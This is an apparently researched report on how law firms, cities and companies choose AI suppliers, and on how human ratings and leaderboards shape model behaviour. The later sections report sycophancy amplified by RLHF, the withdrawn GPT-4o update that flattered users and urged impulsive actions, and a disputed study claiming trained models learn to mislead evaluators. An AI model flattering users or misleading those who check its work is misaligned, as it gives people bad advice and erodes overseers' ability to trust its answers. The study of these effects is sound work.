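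Bloomberg Law reports how many firms train their lawyers and have AI policies, but not how many test a tool before buying it. On average, firms with more than 500 lawyers said that 78% of their lawyers had completed AI training. Some firms do vet products. The chief information officer of Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner told Bloomberg Law that the firm's lawyers were eager to use AI tools, but its limited capacity for vetting, training and governance was holding back adoption.

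Buyers say legal AI is hard to test. In *52% of legal professionals find it difficult to evaluate legal AI vendors*, Leong reports on a January 2026 survey of 50 in-house lawyers by Ivo, which sells AI for reviewing contracts. Sixteen per cent complained of a gap between demonstrations and real performance. One senior counsel saw almost no way to check a tool for hallucinations and legal errors except by redoing its work by hand. The sample is small and Ivo has a product to sell, but Williams cites a survey that found a larger problem, with 83% of in-house legal leaders unable to measure whether their AI spending was working.

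Professional rules depend on lawyers having better evidence than this. The American Bar Association advises lawyers to base how much they check AI output on the tool and the task, and to check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court and studied the state's court rules and bar guidance, argues that the necessary evidence does not exist. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the errors are or how often lawyers catch them.

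According to Williams, legal institutions fill this gap with procedures such as training, checklists and approval. New York's court system approves AI tools for its staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular legal task. A judge or clerk could easily assume that an approved tool is also suited to their work.

### Invented citations in court

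The best-known case of unchecked AI output is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Large firms have made similar mistakes. Bloomberg Law reports that Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for documents full of errors.

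Products made for lawyers can lead to the same trouble. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft of a brief. He worked on the draft for six hours and filed it without properly checking the citations. The disputed citations were all to real authorities, but three quotations did not appear in them. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a heavier sentencing calculation in an earlier case, when the court had upheld that calculation.

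The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed the lawyer from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The judges warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues. The lawyer said he was unfamiliar with the program, so it is unclear whether he relied on it because he trusted the supplier.

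Other lawyers have noticed this kind of error before filing. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found that Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI tools wrote text that "sounds reasonable" but often cited cases that did not support it.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a list called *AI Hallucination Cases* of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. The list had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025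 and 361 in 2026 by the time of the count.

Researchers can't calculate an error rate from these counts without knowing how many filings involved AI and what share of the errors led to a decision on the list. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 documents written with AI, 1% of them contain a false citation, and a fifth of those errors lead to a listed decision. The list would grow by 200. It would also grow by 200 if lawyers filed 400,000 such documents, 0.5% contained a false citation, and a tenth of those errors led to a listed decision, even though the error rate would be half as high.

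For the same reason, the recent fall in cases is hard to interpret. Charlotin, who thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the fall largely to better models. That may well be right, but lawyers may also be checking more, and other decisions from recent months may still come to light. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, though the newest model it mentions, GPT-5.1, is no longer current.

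The list is also a poor basis for comparing groups or products. In Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), people representing themselves account for 64% of entries and lawyers for 18%, but Lee warns that these shares do not establish who makes more errors. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers named a tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may come first simply because more lawyers use it; Hicks cites a survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI at work.

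### Do firms buy because they trust the supplier?

Kaminsky (2026), in *Why Law Firms Don’t Buy Tech, They Buy Trust*, claims that advanced technology may get a law firm to consider a supplier, but trust persuades the firm to buy. Kaminsky writes from the supplier's side, in a newsletter about marketing. People who sell to law firms see many purchases up close, but they don't see all of a firm's reasons and may mistake other reasons for trust.

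One reason is access to legal databases. Westlaw and LexisNexis hold large collections of cases, statutes and commentary that many lawyers already use every day. Their AI tools search those collections on the same platforms, so a lawyer might use the tools for convenience without thinking they are especially accurate. Vals AI found that specialist products had better sources, which also gives firms a reason to prefer these products apart from the supplier's reputation.

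Confidentiality is another reason to rely on a particular legal AI tool. Lawyers have a duty to protect clients' information, and Bloomberg Law lists leaks of sensitive data among the risks that firms' AI policies must manage. A firm may reasonably choose a supplier that promises in its contract to keep documents private, even if a public chatbot answers questions just as well. This reason overlaps with trust, however, because a firm usually cannot see what happens to its data and has to believe the supplier's promise.

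Clients also push firms to adopt AI. A managing partner at Norton Rose Fulbright told Bloomberg Law that most of the firm's clients expect lawyers to use it, though some in highly regulated sectors are more cautious. At Eversheds Sutherland, lawyers ask to join pilots because they don't want to fall behind. Such pressure can explain why a firm buys AI but not why it chooses one supplier over another.

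Bloomberg Law reports that many firms sign contracts for only one year to keep their options open. This suggests that their trust in suppliers has limits, though the firms say they do it because new products appear so quickly, not because they doubt the accuracy of the ones they have. Renewal figures would be better evidence of whether firms choose by measured performance. In 2024 Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI, so if they do, some of Westlaw's customers should have switched or demanded a new test before renewing. If few did, possible reasons include trust and the cost of changing databases.

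## How do companies and public agencies choose an AI supplier?

US cities tend to choose AI suppliers by price, data security and fit with the software they already have. They often sign a contract before anyone has tested how the product behaves. Companies' purchases are harder to study because most surveys of business buyers come from firms with a commercial interest in the results.

The most detailed account of public purchases is *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees who oversaw technology purchases in seven cities. They found the cities, most of them large, through personal contacts and did not interview suppliers. Several cities were only beginning to write rules for AI, so their practices may have changed since.

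### Shortlists and demonstrations

When a city makes a formal purchase, it usually starts with a request for proposals, which describes what the city needs and asks suppliers to respond in writing. In one city, a panel of ten employees gave each proposal up to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. A supplier could do well on both of these criteria even if its chatbot regularly made things up. The panel then invited the three best suppliers to give live demonstrations.

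Companies can also draw up a shortlist from public benchmarks, standard tests whose results anyone can look up. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), Hudson, who works for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, explains why a bank might do this instead of running its own tests. Before testing a model in-house, the bank has to check the supplier's security, agree how the supplier will handle data and set up access controls. New models appear so often that doing this for every candidate would take too long.

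Hudson combined the published scores of 288 models on 452 benchmarks into ratings for 38 areas of banking. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how widely its ten best recent scores are spread, what share of recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are. In Hudson's example, a benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054, so it has little effect on the ratings even though it separates the best models well.

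This method is sensible for ranking models but poor for finding out whether any of them is safe enough. If the ten best models all failed a safety test with similar scores, the test would get almost no weight. A test that few developers report would also get little weight, a weakness that Hudson acknowledges for specialised compliance tests. Developers supply many of the scores themselves, so they could reduce a test's influence by not publishing their results. Hudson presents the method as research, not as the bank's way of buying AI, and says that any model would need further review before use.

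Buyers often first see a product at work in a demonstration, but the supplier chooses what to show. According to Johnson and colleagues, sales representatives strongly influenced what cities believed about the benefits and harms of AI. One team bought a chatbot service without considering hallucinations or discussing the risk of inaccurate answers with the supplier. Demonstrations are probably so influential because far more people can follow one than can interpret a table of error rates.

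Some cities now send suppliers a standard list of questions about training data and test results. Suppliers often refuse to answer, saying the information is their intellectual property. When they do answer, the city may not be able to interpret the answers. A privacy manager in a large city said her department asked for a model's R-squared, the share of variation its predictions account for, but had nobody who knew what value was good enough. Suppliers also test their products on their own private datasets, so buyers cannot compare one company's figures with another's.

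### Security review

In many of the cities, the IT department's review was the only check that applied to AI. Reviewers typically looked at protection against data breaches, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. They did not usually ask whether a system's predictions were valid, or whether it would work on people who differed from those in its training data. Johnson and colleagues trace this to ordinary software reviews, which assume that a program does what its makers designed it to do. This assumption is fair for a payroll program, but a language model can work as designed and still give a false answer.

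Reviewers also have familiar documents for judging security. A supplier can show an ISO 27001 certificate, which confirms that it follows an international standard for managing information security, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses how it protects customers' data. IT staff can reject a supplier that lacks these documents, but they have no equally familiar document about false or harmful answers. If the form has a line for security and none for behaviour, a product with the right certificates passes. Colleagues may then assume the approval covers more than it does, as with the AI tools that New York's courts approve for their staff.

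Security is part of alignment, since nobody can legitimately want a system that leaks their personal data. But a housing department's chatbot could store every tenant's records securely and still wrongly tell a tenant that the landlord may change the locks. Johnson and colleagues show that reviews often omit such errors. They do not show that staff take a security certificate as proof of good answers, and how often staff do this is unknown.

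The order of the checks also matters. When security review comes first, as Hudson describes, a model that behaves better but lacks the paperwork never reaches the test that would show its better behavior. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) makes a similar point about finance departments, where a supplier's data retention terms can matter more than benchmark scores. This is reasonable for a company with confidential accounts, but the company may then choose a product only because it has the best contract.

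City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they would like a third party to vet AI systems for them. Researchers at Princeton recommend that organisations require certification of a system's reliability before they deploy it. They would set a higher standard for systems that act alone than for assistants whose work a person reviews. They would not accept a customer service system that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably.

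### Pilots, contracts and renewals

A pilot shows the buyer how a system handles the buyer's own cases, but suppliers often keep their products behind a paywall, and the cities had to sign a contract for access. Three interviewees regretted the terms they had agreed to after the system had caused harm. One city found that its contract allowed only five phone calls for support. Licence fees need not prevent a pilot, since one city paid just $5 to try generative AI. Finding staff who can design a test and judge the answers is probably harder, and some cities asked academic researchers to help.

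Companies that test AI before release can still miss serious problems. In June 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 self-selected respondents at organisations with at least 100 employees. *The agent evaluation gap* reports that half said their organisation had released an AI feature in the past year that passed its internal tests and then failed a customer. VentureBeat counted both incorrect AI answers and broken processes as failures, and did not measure how much harm they did.

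Contracts can also stop buyers from examining what they have bought. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied systems that predict which students are likely to drop out, so that colleges can help them. Suppliers' contracts generally forbid a college to inspect or alter the model, so it can only adjust the predictions afterwards. The researchers tested six such adjustments on their own model, using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, under the restrictions a contract would impose.

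The adjustments moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the differences between groups. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because they classed groups as advantaged or disadvantaged by size rather than by how the students were doing. A college could see its fairness figures improve while some students remained just as likely to miss out on help. This was a simulation at one college, but it shows how a buyer's own measurements can mislead it when it has access only to a system's outputs.

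A buyer renewing a contract has usually used the product for a year or more and should know much more about it than before. Yet suppliers often gave the cities no evaluation of how their systems had performed. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detector still worked and had to devise its own measures. Four interviewees described evaluating systems themselves. Seven thought the supplier should do it, although suppliers have little reason to report bad results.

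Companies also tend to monitor the wrong thing for this purpose. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% monitored only whether their AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as changing software, as well as answer questions) were running properly, and 23% automatically checked whether the answers were right. Monitoring only whether an agent is running properly doesn't catch a wrong answer delivered quickly and without an error message.

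Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, advises buyers to agree on written measures of success before launch and to cap renewal prices in the contract. Sweeney is a consultant who sells this kind of advice, but the advice about measures is sound. A company that never recorded how well its staff did the work before it adopted the AI cannot tell at renewal whether the AI does it better.

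### Purchases that bypass review

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without a competitive process. They base this on interviews, not a count of purchases. In many cities, employees can buy anything below a certain price with a government payment card, and nobody reviews some of these purchases. Free services and donated software can also go unreviewed.

Price is a poor guide to the risks of AI, though a procurement director explained that price limits are meant to direct attention to the riskiest projects. One city employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have exposed residents' information. A free chatbot can also give the same bad advice as an expensive one.

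Cities sometimes adopt a contract that another government has negotiated. This saves time, but they often accept its terms unchanged, and the first government may not have tested the product either. In other cases, a supplier adds AI to software the city already uses, so the city gets AI without choosing an AI supplier. Six interviewees described trouble turning such features off. Hospitals often get AI in the same way, through their record systems.

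Three of the cities had set up a separate review for AI, which could also cover free and cheap products. Its effect depended on how much power the reviewers had. In one city, where the review was compulsory, an IT director refused to buy a product after the supplier told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Elsewhere, reviewers could object but not decide, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards.

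### What buyers say matters

Cost was a central concern for the cities, and four interviewees described rejecting AI systems as too expensive. The cities differed more over privacy. Those with established privacy programmes or surveillance laws asked suppliers about consent and training data, while employees elsewhere spoke more favourably of AI for policing. A city's criteria for AI systems therefore depended partly on rules it had written for other technology.

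Business buyers also value price and convenience. VentureBeat asked respondents what had most influenced their choice of supplier for AI evaluation tools, and 28% said cost, 27% ease of integration and 24% accuracy. The gap between cost and accuracy is about six people, so the order means little. Still, three-quarters of respondents put something else ahead of accuracy, even though evaluation tools are meant to give accurate results.

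Respondents rank safety higher when asked about it directly. According to Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026), 83% of business leaders in a survey by Caylent considered stronger guardrails as important as, or more important than, a more intelligent model for speeding up their adoption of agents. Caylent sells cloud and AI services, so it benefits if companies think they need help with controls.

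The guardrails in Caylent's survey included approval steps, activity logs and ways to undo an agent's changes. These controls limit the damage when a model misbehaves, but they don't show that it behaves well. A company with good controls might sensibly use a model it doesn't fully trust.

### Do organisations deploy AI they distrust?

Organisations may buy AI mainly because they expect benefits or fear falling behind, in which case looking trustworthy would matter much less to adoption. Several surveys seem to support this. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey run by Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring IT systems. Of the IT professionals surveyed, 63% had increased spending on AI, while hesitation about it had risen by four percentage points.

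These totals do not show that the same companies both hesitated more and spent more. Companies may also have spent more simply because they were satisfied with the results. In the same survey, 91% said that the returns on their AI projects had met or exceeded their goals, up from 87% in 2025. Sweeney cites a less favourable survey of 1,303 people by Gartner, a research and advisory company. Only 22% of organisations in that survey had adopted AI across several business units or put it first in their plans, yet 85% of the heads of business functions planned to spend more, so some of this spending must be based on hope of future returns.

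Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato paid for a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders (Lichtenberg, 2025). Only 6% fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes on their own. But 86% said their companies would invest more in agents over the next two years (Fortune, 2025). Most respondents trusted agents more outside core business areas, so companies that distrust agents may still buy them but keep them away from their most important work.

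Programmers also use AI they don't trust. Syzygysys' *The Governance Gap* cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools and only 29% trusted their accuracy. A tool that is often wrong can still be worth having because programmers can test its code before using it.

The best-known academic evidence is about the public. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,008 US adults in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Participants read about imaginary AI systems for driving, surgery, armed drones, police surveillance and social media moderation, then rated their support for each use and their trust in it. Support was higher than trust in every area, but only by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.2 points on the original five-point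 scale).

Accuracy had a larger effect than that gap. Describing a system as 99% accurate rather than 85% raised support by 0.39 points and trust by 0.37. People therefore took performance into account when they were told about it, but buyers seldom have such a clear and credible figure.

In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues looked for beliefs that might explain people's attitudes. Fear of missing out helped explain them, as did the beliefs that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, that AI can replace human work efficiently and that better safeguards will come. But the results were nearly the same for trust as for support, so these beliefs don't explain why support was higher than trust. Kreps and colleagues say that the experiment did not directly study this gap.

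The evidence therefore supports only a weak version of the rival account. Expected benefits seem to matter more than trust when an organisation decides whether to use AI, but trust seems to matter more when it decides how much to let the AI do. None of these surveys shows why buyers preferred one supplier to another.

### Do buyers respond to new evidence?

VentureBeat has repeatedly asked whether companies would let an agent change live systems based on automated test results, without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used agents said they allowed this or planned to, compared with 56% in August. VentureBeat ran the surveys itself, with separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part.

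Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with agents. The July survey had 108, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), and about 91 of them worked at organisations with agents if the share was the same as in August. If both samples were random, the 95% margin of error on the 19-point difference would be about 13 points, so the true fall would lie between roughly 6 and 32 points.

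The samples were not random, however, and the two groups may have differed. Plumb notes that 53% of August's respondents had the final say over AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. This difference can't explain the fall, because these respondents were more willing than average to drop human approval in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. The share willing to do so also fell within this group, from 88% to 61%.

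The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely change their testing tools that quickly, so August's respondents probably came from rather different companies. If so, that difference may also explain some of the fall in willingness to drop human approval.

Readers can use the June survey to separate current practice from plans. These figures are lower than Plumb's headline figures because they cover all respondents, including those without agents.

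| Changes to live systems without human approval | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some | 34% | 27% |
| Working towards it within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |

The share of companies that already allowed such changes fell by an amount small enough to be chance. The share that planned to allow them fell further, and plans are easier to abandon than working systems. At most, the surveys suggest that some companies became more cautious about their next step. Plumb points out that the cause is unknown. The essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for slower AI development can't be the cause, because it appeared in September.

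Between June and July, the share of companies reporting a failure that customers noticed barely changed, from 50% to 49%, but the share that fully trusted automated tests rose from 5% to 13%, or from about 8 people to 14. According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the increase came mainly from companies that had not had such a failure, as one would expect if people judge tests by their own experience.

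Companies that had suffered an AI failure were the most likely to remove human approval. They may have refused to learn from the failure, or they may use more AI than other companies. A company that releases fifty agents is more likely to see one fail than one that releases two, and it has more reason to automate its approvals. Researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after a failure to tell these explanations apart.

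A survey by Harness, which sells software for testing and releasing code, gives another reason to doubt that organisations base their confidence on evidence. Of those surveyed, 74% were confident that their tests would catch a serious failure, but only 19% had an automatic check that blocked every bad release. Harness also found no statistically significant relationship between an organisation's confidence in its security and whether it had suffered a security incident. A buyer may therefore learn little about the actual security of a supplier's existing customers by asking how secure they feel.

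## How does user approval shape the models themselves?

User approval affects AI models before anyone buys them, because developers train models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. If people prefer an answer because it is pleasant or agrees with them, training can make the next model more pleasant and agreeable without making it more accurate.

### From ratings to training

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers, and after that on rewards, which are scores for the model's own answers. A common method for producing these rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers by how likely people are to prefer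 them. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The formula has no separate term for truth, so correct answers score higher only to the extent that raters choose them.

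Suppose a user believes, wrongly, that antibiotics will cure a cold. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the raters' choices imply that a warm, reassuring style adds 1.2 points to an answer and that an error subtracts only 0.8, because many raters miss it. A blunt correction scores 0, and a warm answer that endorses the mistake scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. According to the formula, people will prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time.

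Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually limit how far a model may move from its original behaviour. Under the standard method, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 100%, where β is the strength of the training. If the original model endorsed the mistake 20% of the time and bluntly corrected it 80% of the time, training would have this effect:

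| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that endorse the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 93% |

A warm correction would score 1.2, more than both answers, so a model could in principle learn to be both warm and correct. But people often like an answer because it agrees with them, and a correct answer can't agree with them when they are wrong.

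Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Under mild training, a model becomes more sycophantic on a question if answers that agree with the user's false belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to make the model more sycophantic. The effect is small if the original model rarely agrees with the false belief. In the example above, a model that endorsed the mistake 1% of the time would endorse it only 7% of the time after training at a strength of 5.

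The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose raters favour an answer that agrees with the user by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average reward would still favour correcting the user, because the one near-unanimous rejection counts for more in the formula than the nine slight preferences.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on human feedback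 therefore seems to make models more likely to correct users in most cases, but less likely in a large minority. Companies' private reward models may differ.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be worse when users rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. It would apply to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers, since the person who clicks them is usually the one whose belief is in question.

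### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, partly on clicks on those buttons, and had to withdraw it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

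A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company combines many reward signals. These reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like them. The update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

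OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change. User ratings probably contributed, but its account doesn't show that they would have caused the problem on their own.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compared the old and new versions in ordinary use, seemed to like it. None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

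The A/B test measured perceived alignment. The expert testers had only their impressions, but these were closer to the truth. A developer can test a model on thousands of real users and learn only how much they like it.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give expert testers' opinions more weight, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret bad advice, but users may still be satisfied with a chatbot that has flattered them for a year.

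### Training models to be warmer

Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate, even when no ratings are used. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*), had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four models with publicly available weights on the rewritten replies.

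The warm models made more errors on all four sets of test questions. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. On average, warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but that probably reflects particular models and conditions, so the average is a better guide to the typical effect.

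The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. In an example from the researchers' institution, the Oxford Internet Institute, most models dismiss the idea that coughing can prevent a heart attack as a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

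Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. When they trained the models the same way on cold, concise replies, three of the models stayed about as accurate as before or became more accurate, which suggests that warmth caused the errors. The warm models' answers were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference. Telling a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

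Ordinary safety tests would have missed most of this. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The experiment shows that changing a model's style can also make it less accurate. It used a simpler kind of training than large developers may use, so the result may not hold for every warm chatbot. Developers may also gain little from making models warmer, since users' trust depends much more on apparent competence than on warmth.

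### How users respond to sycophancy

People trust sycophantic models more and say they are more likely to use them again, even though these models seem to give worse advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although other forum members had agreed that these writers were in the wrong.

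The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

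Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9–15% higher. Trust was 6–9% higher and participants' stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher in the experiments where Cheng and colleagues report percentage changes for these measures. Some participants described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". A developer that chose between the two models by user ratings would choose the sycophantic one, which made people less willing to apologise.

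The differences in ratings are modest. Participants stated their intentions after one conversation, so the experiments don't show how many would come back. Cheng and colleagues also compared endorsement only with disapproval, without a neutral condition, because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Users might like flattery no more than a tactful reply that explains the other person's point of view.

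Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of replies while keeping the verdict fixed, and found that a warmer, more human tone did not change how far the replies convinced participants that they were in the right. A developer therefore can't fix sycophancy by making the same bad advice sound more neutral. This is consistent with the results on warmth training, because when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm, the models' verdicts changed too.

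### Can training make errors harder to spot?

An experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, appeared to show that RLHF teaches models to deceive the people who check their answers. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, depending on the task and the reward, although its accuracy barely improved. In one version of the experiment, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers to the story questions after training, up from 41% before. The share of wrong programs accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

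Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in this experiment. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one version of the story task with the full text, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, so they have refuted only part of the original result.

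The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They distinguish such feedback from the judgements of paid annotators, whom a developer can supply with the relevant documents. A patient who gives medical advice a thumbs-up usually has nothing to check it against.

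### Leaderboards that rank models by votes

Public leaderboards also reward models for pleasing people. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. Developers can also train on such votes, as Wen and colleagues did for one of their reward models.

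In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated how much of a model's score came from style. They added terms to the scoring formula to account for differences between two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The length term is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so 20 extra words count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 words (20/60 = 0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02).

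Length had by far the largest effect of these features. After adjusting for them, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. A buyer who used the unadjusted ranking would have favoured some models partly for the length and formatting of their answers.

LMArena later added emojis and emotional tone to its ranking adjustment. It found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Even with tone included, the coefficient for length was about eight times that for headings, according to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The adjustment lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7.

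These adjustments help, but adjusting for length can remove some real quality, since a longer answer may win because it explains more. The adjustments also don't account for whether an answer agrees with a mistaken user, so a sycophantic model could keep its advantage. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

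The experimental Llama 4 model caused a dispute in April 2025 because it was not the version Meta had released to the public. A buyer can learn little from one version's high score about another version that behaves differently. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. The site let some large companies test variants privately and publish only the scores they liked.

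Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If chance typically moved each score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the chosen model could correct this inflation, but not the advantage of a variant that voters liked for its enthusiasm, since new voters would probably like it for the same reason.

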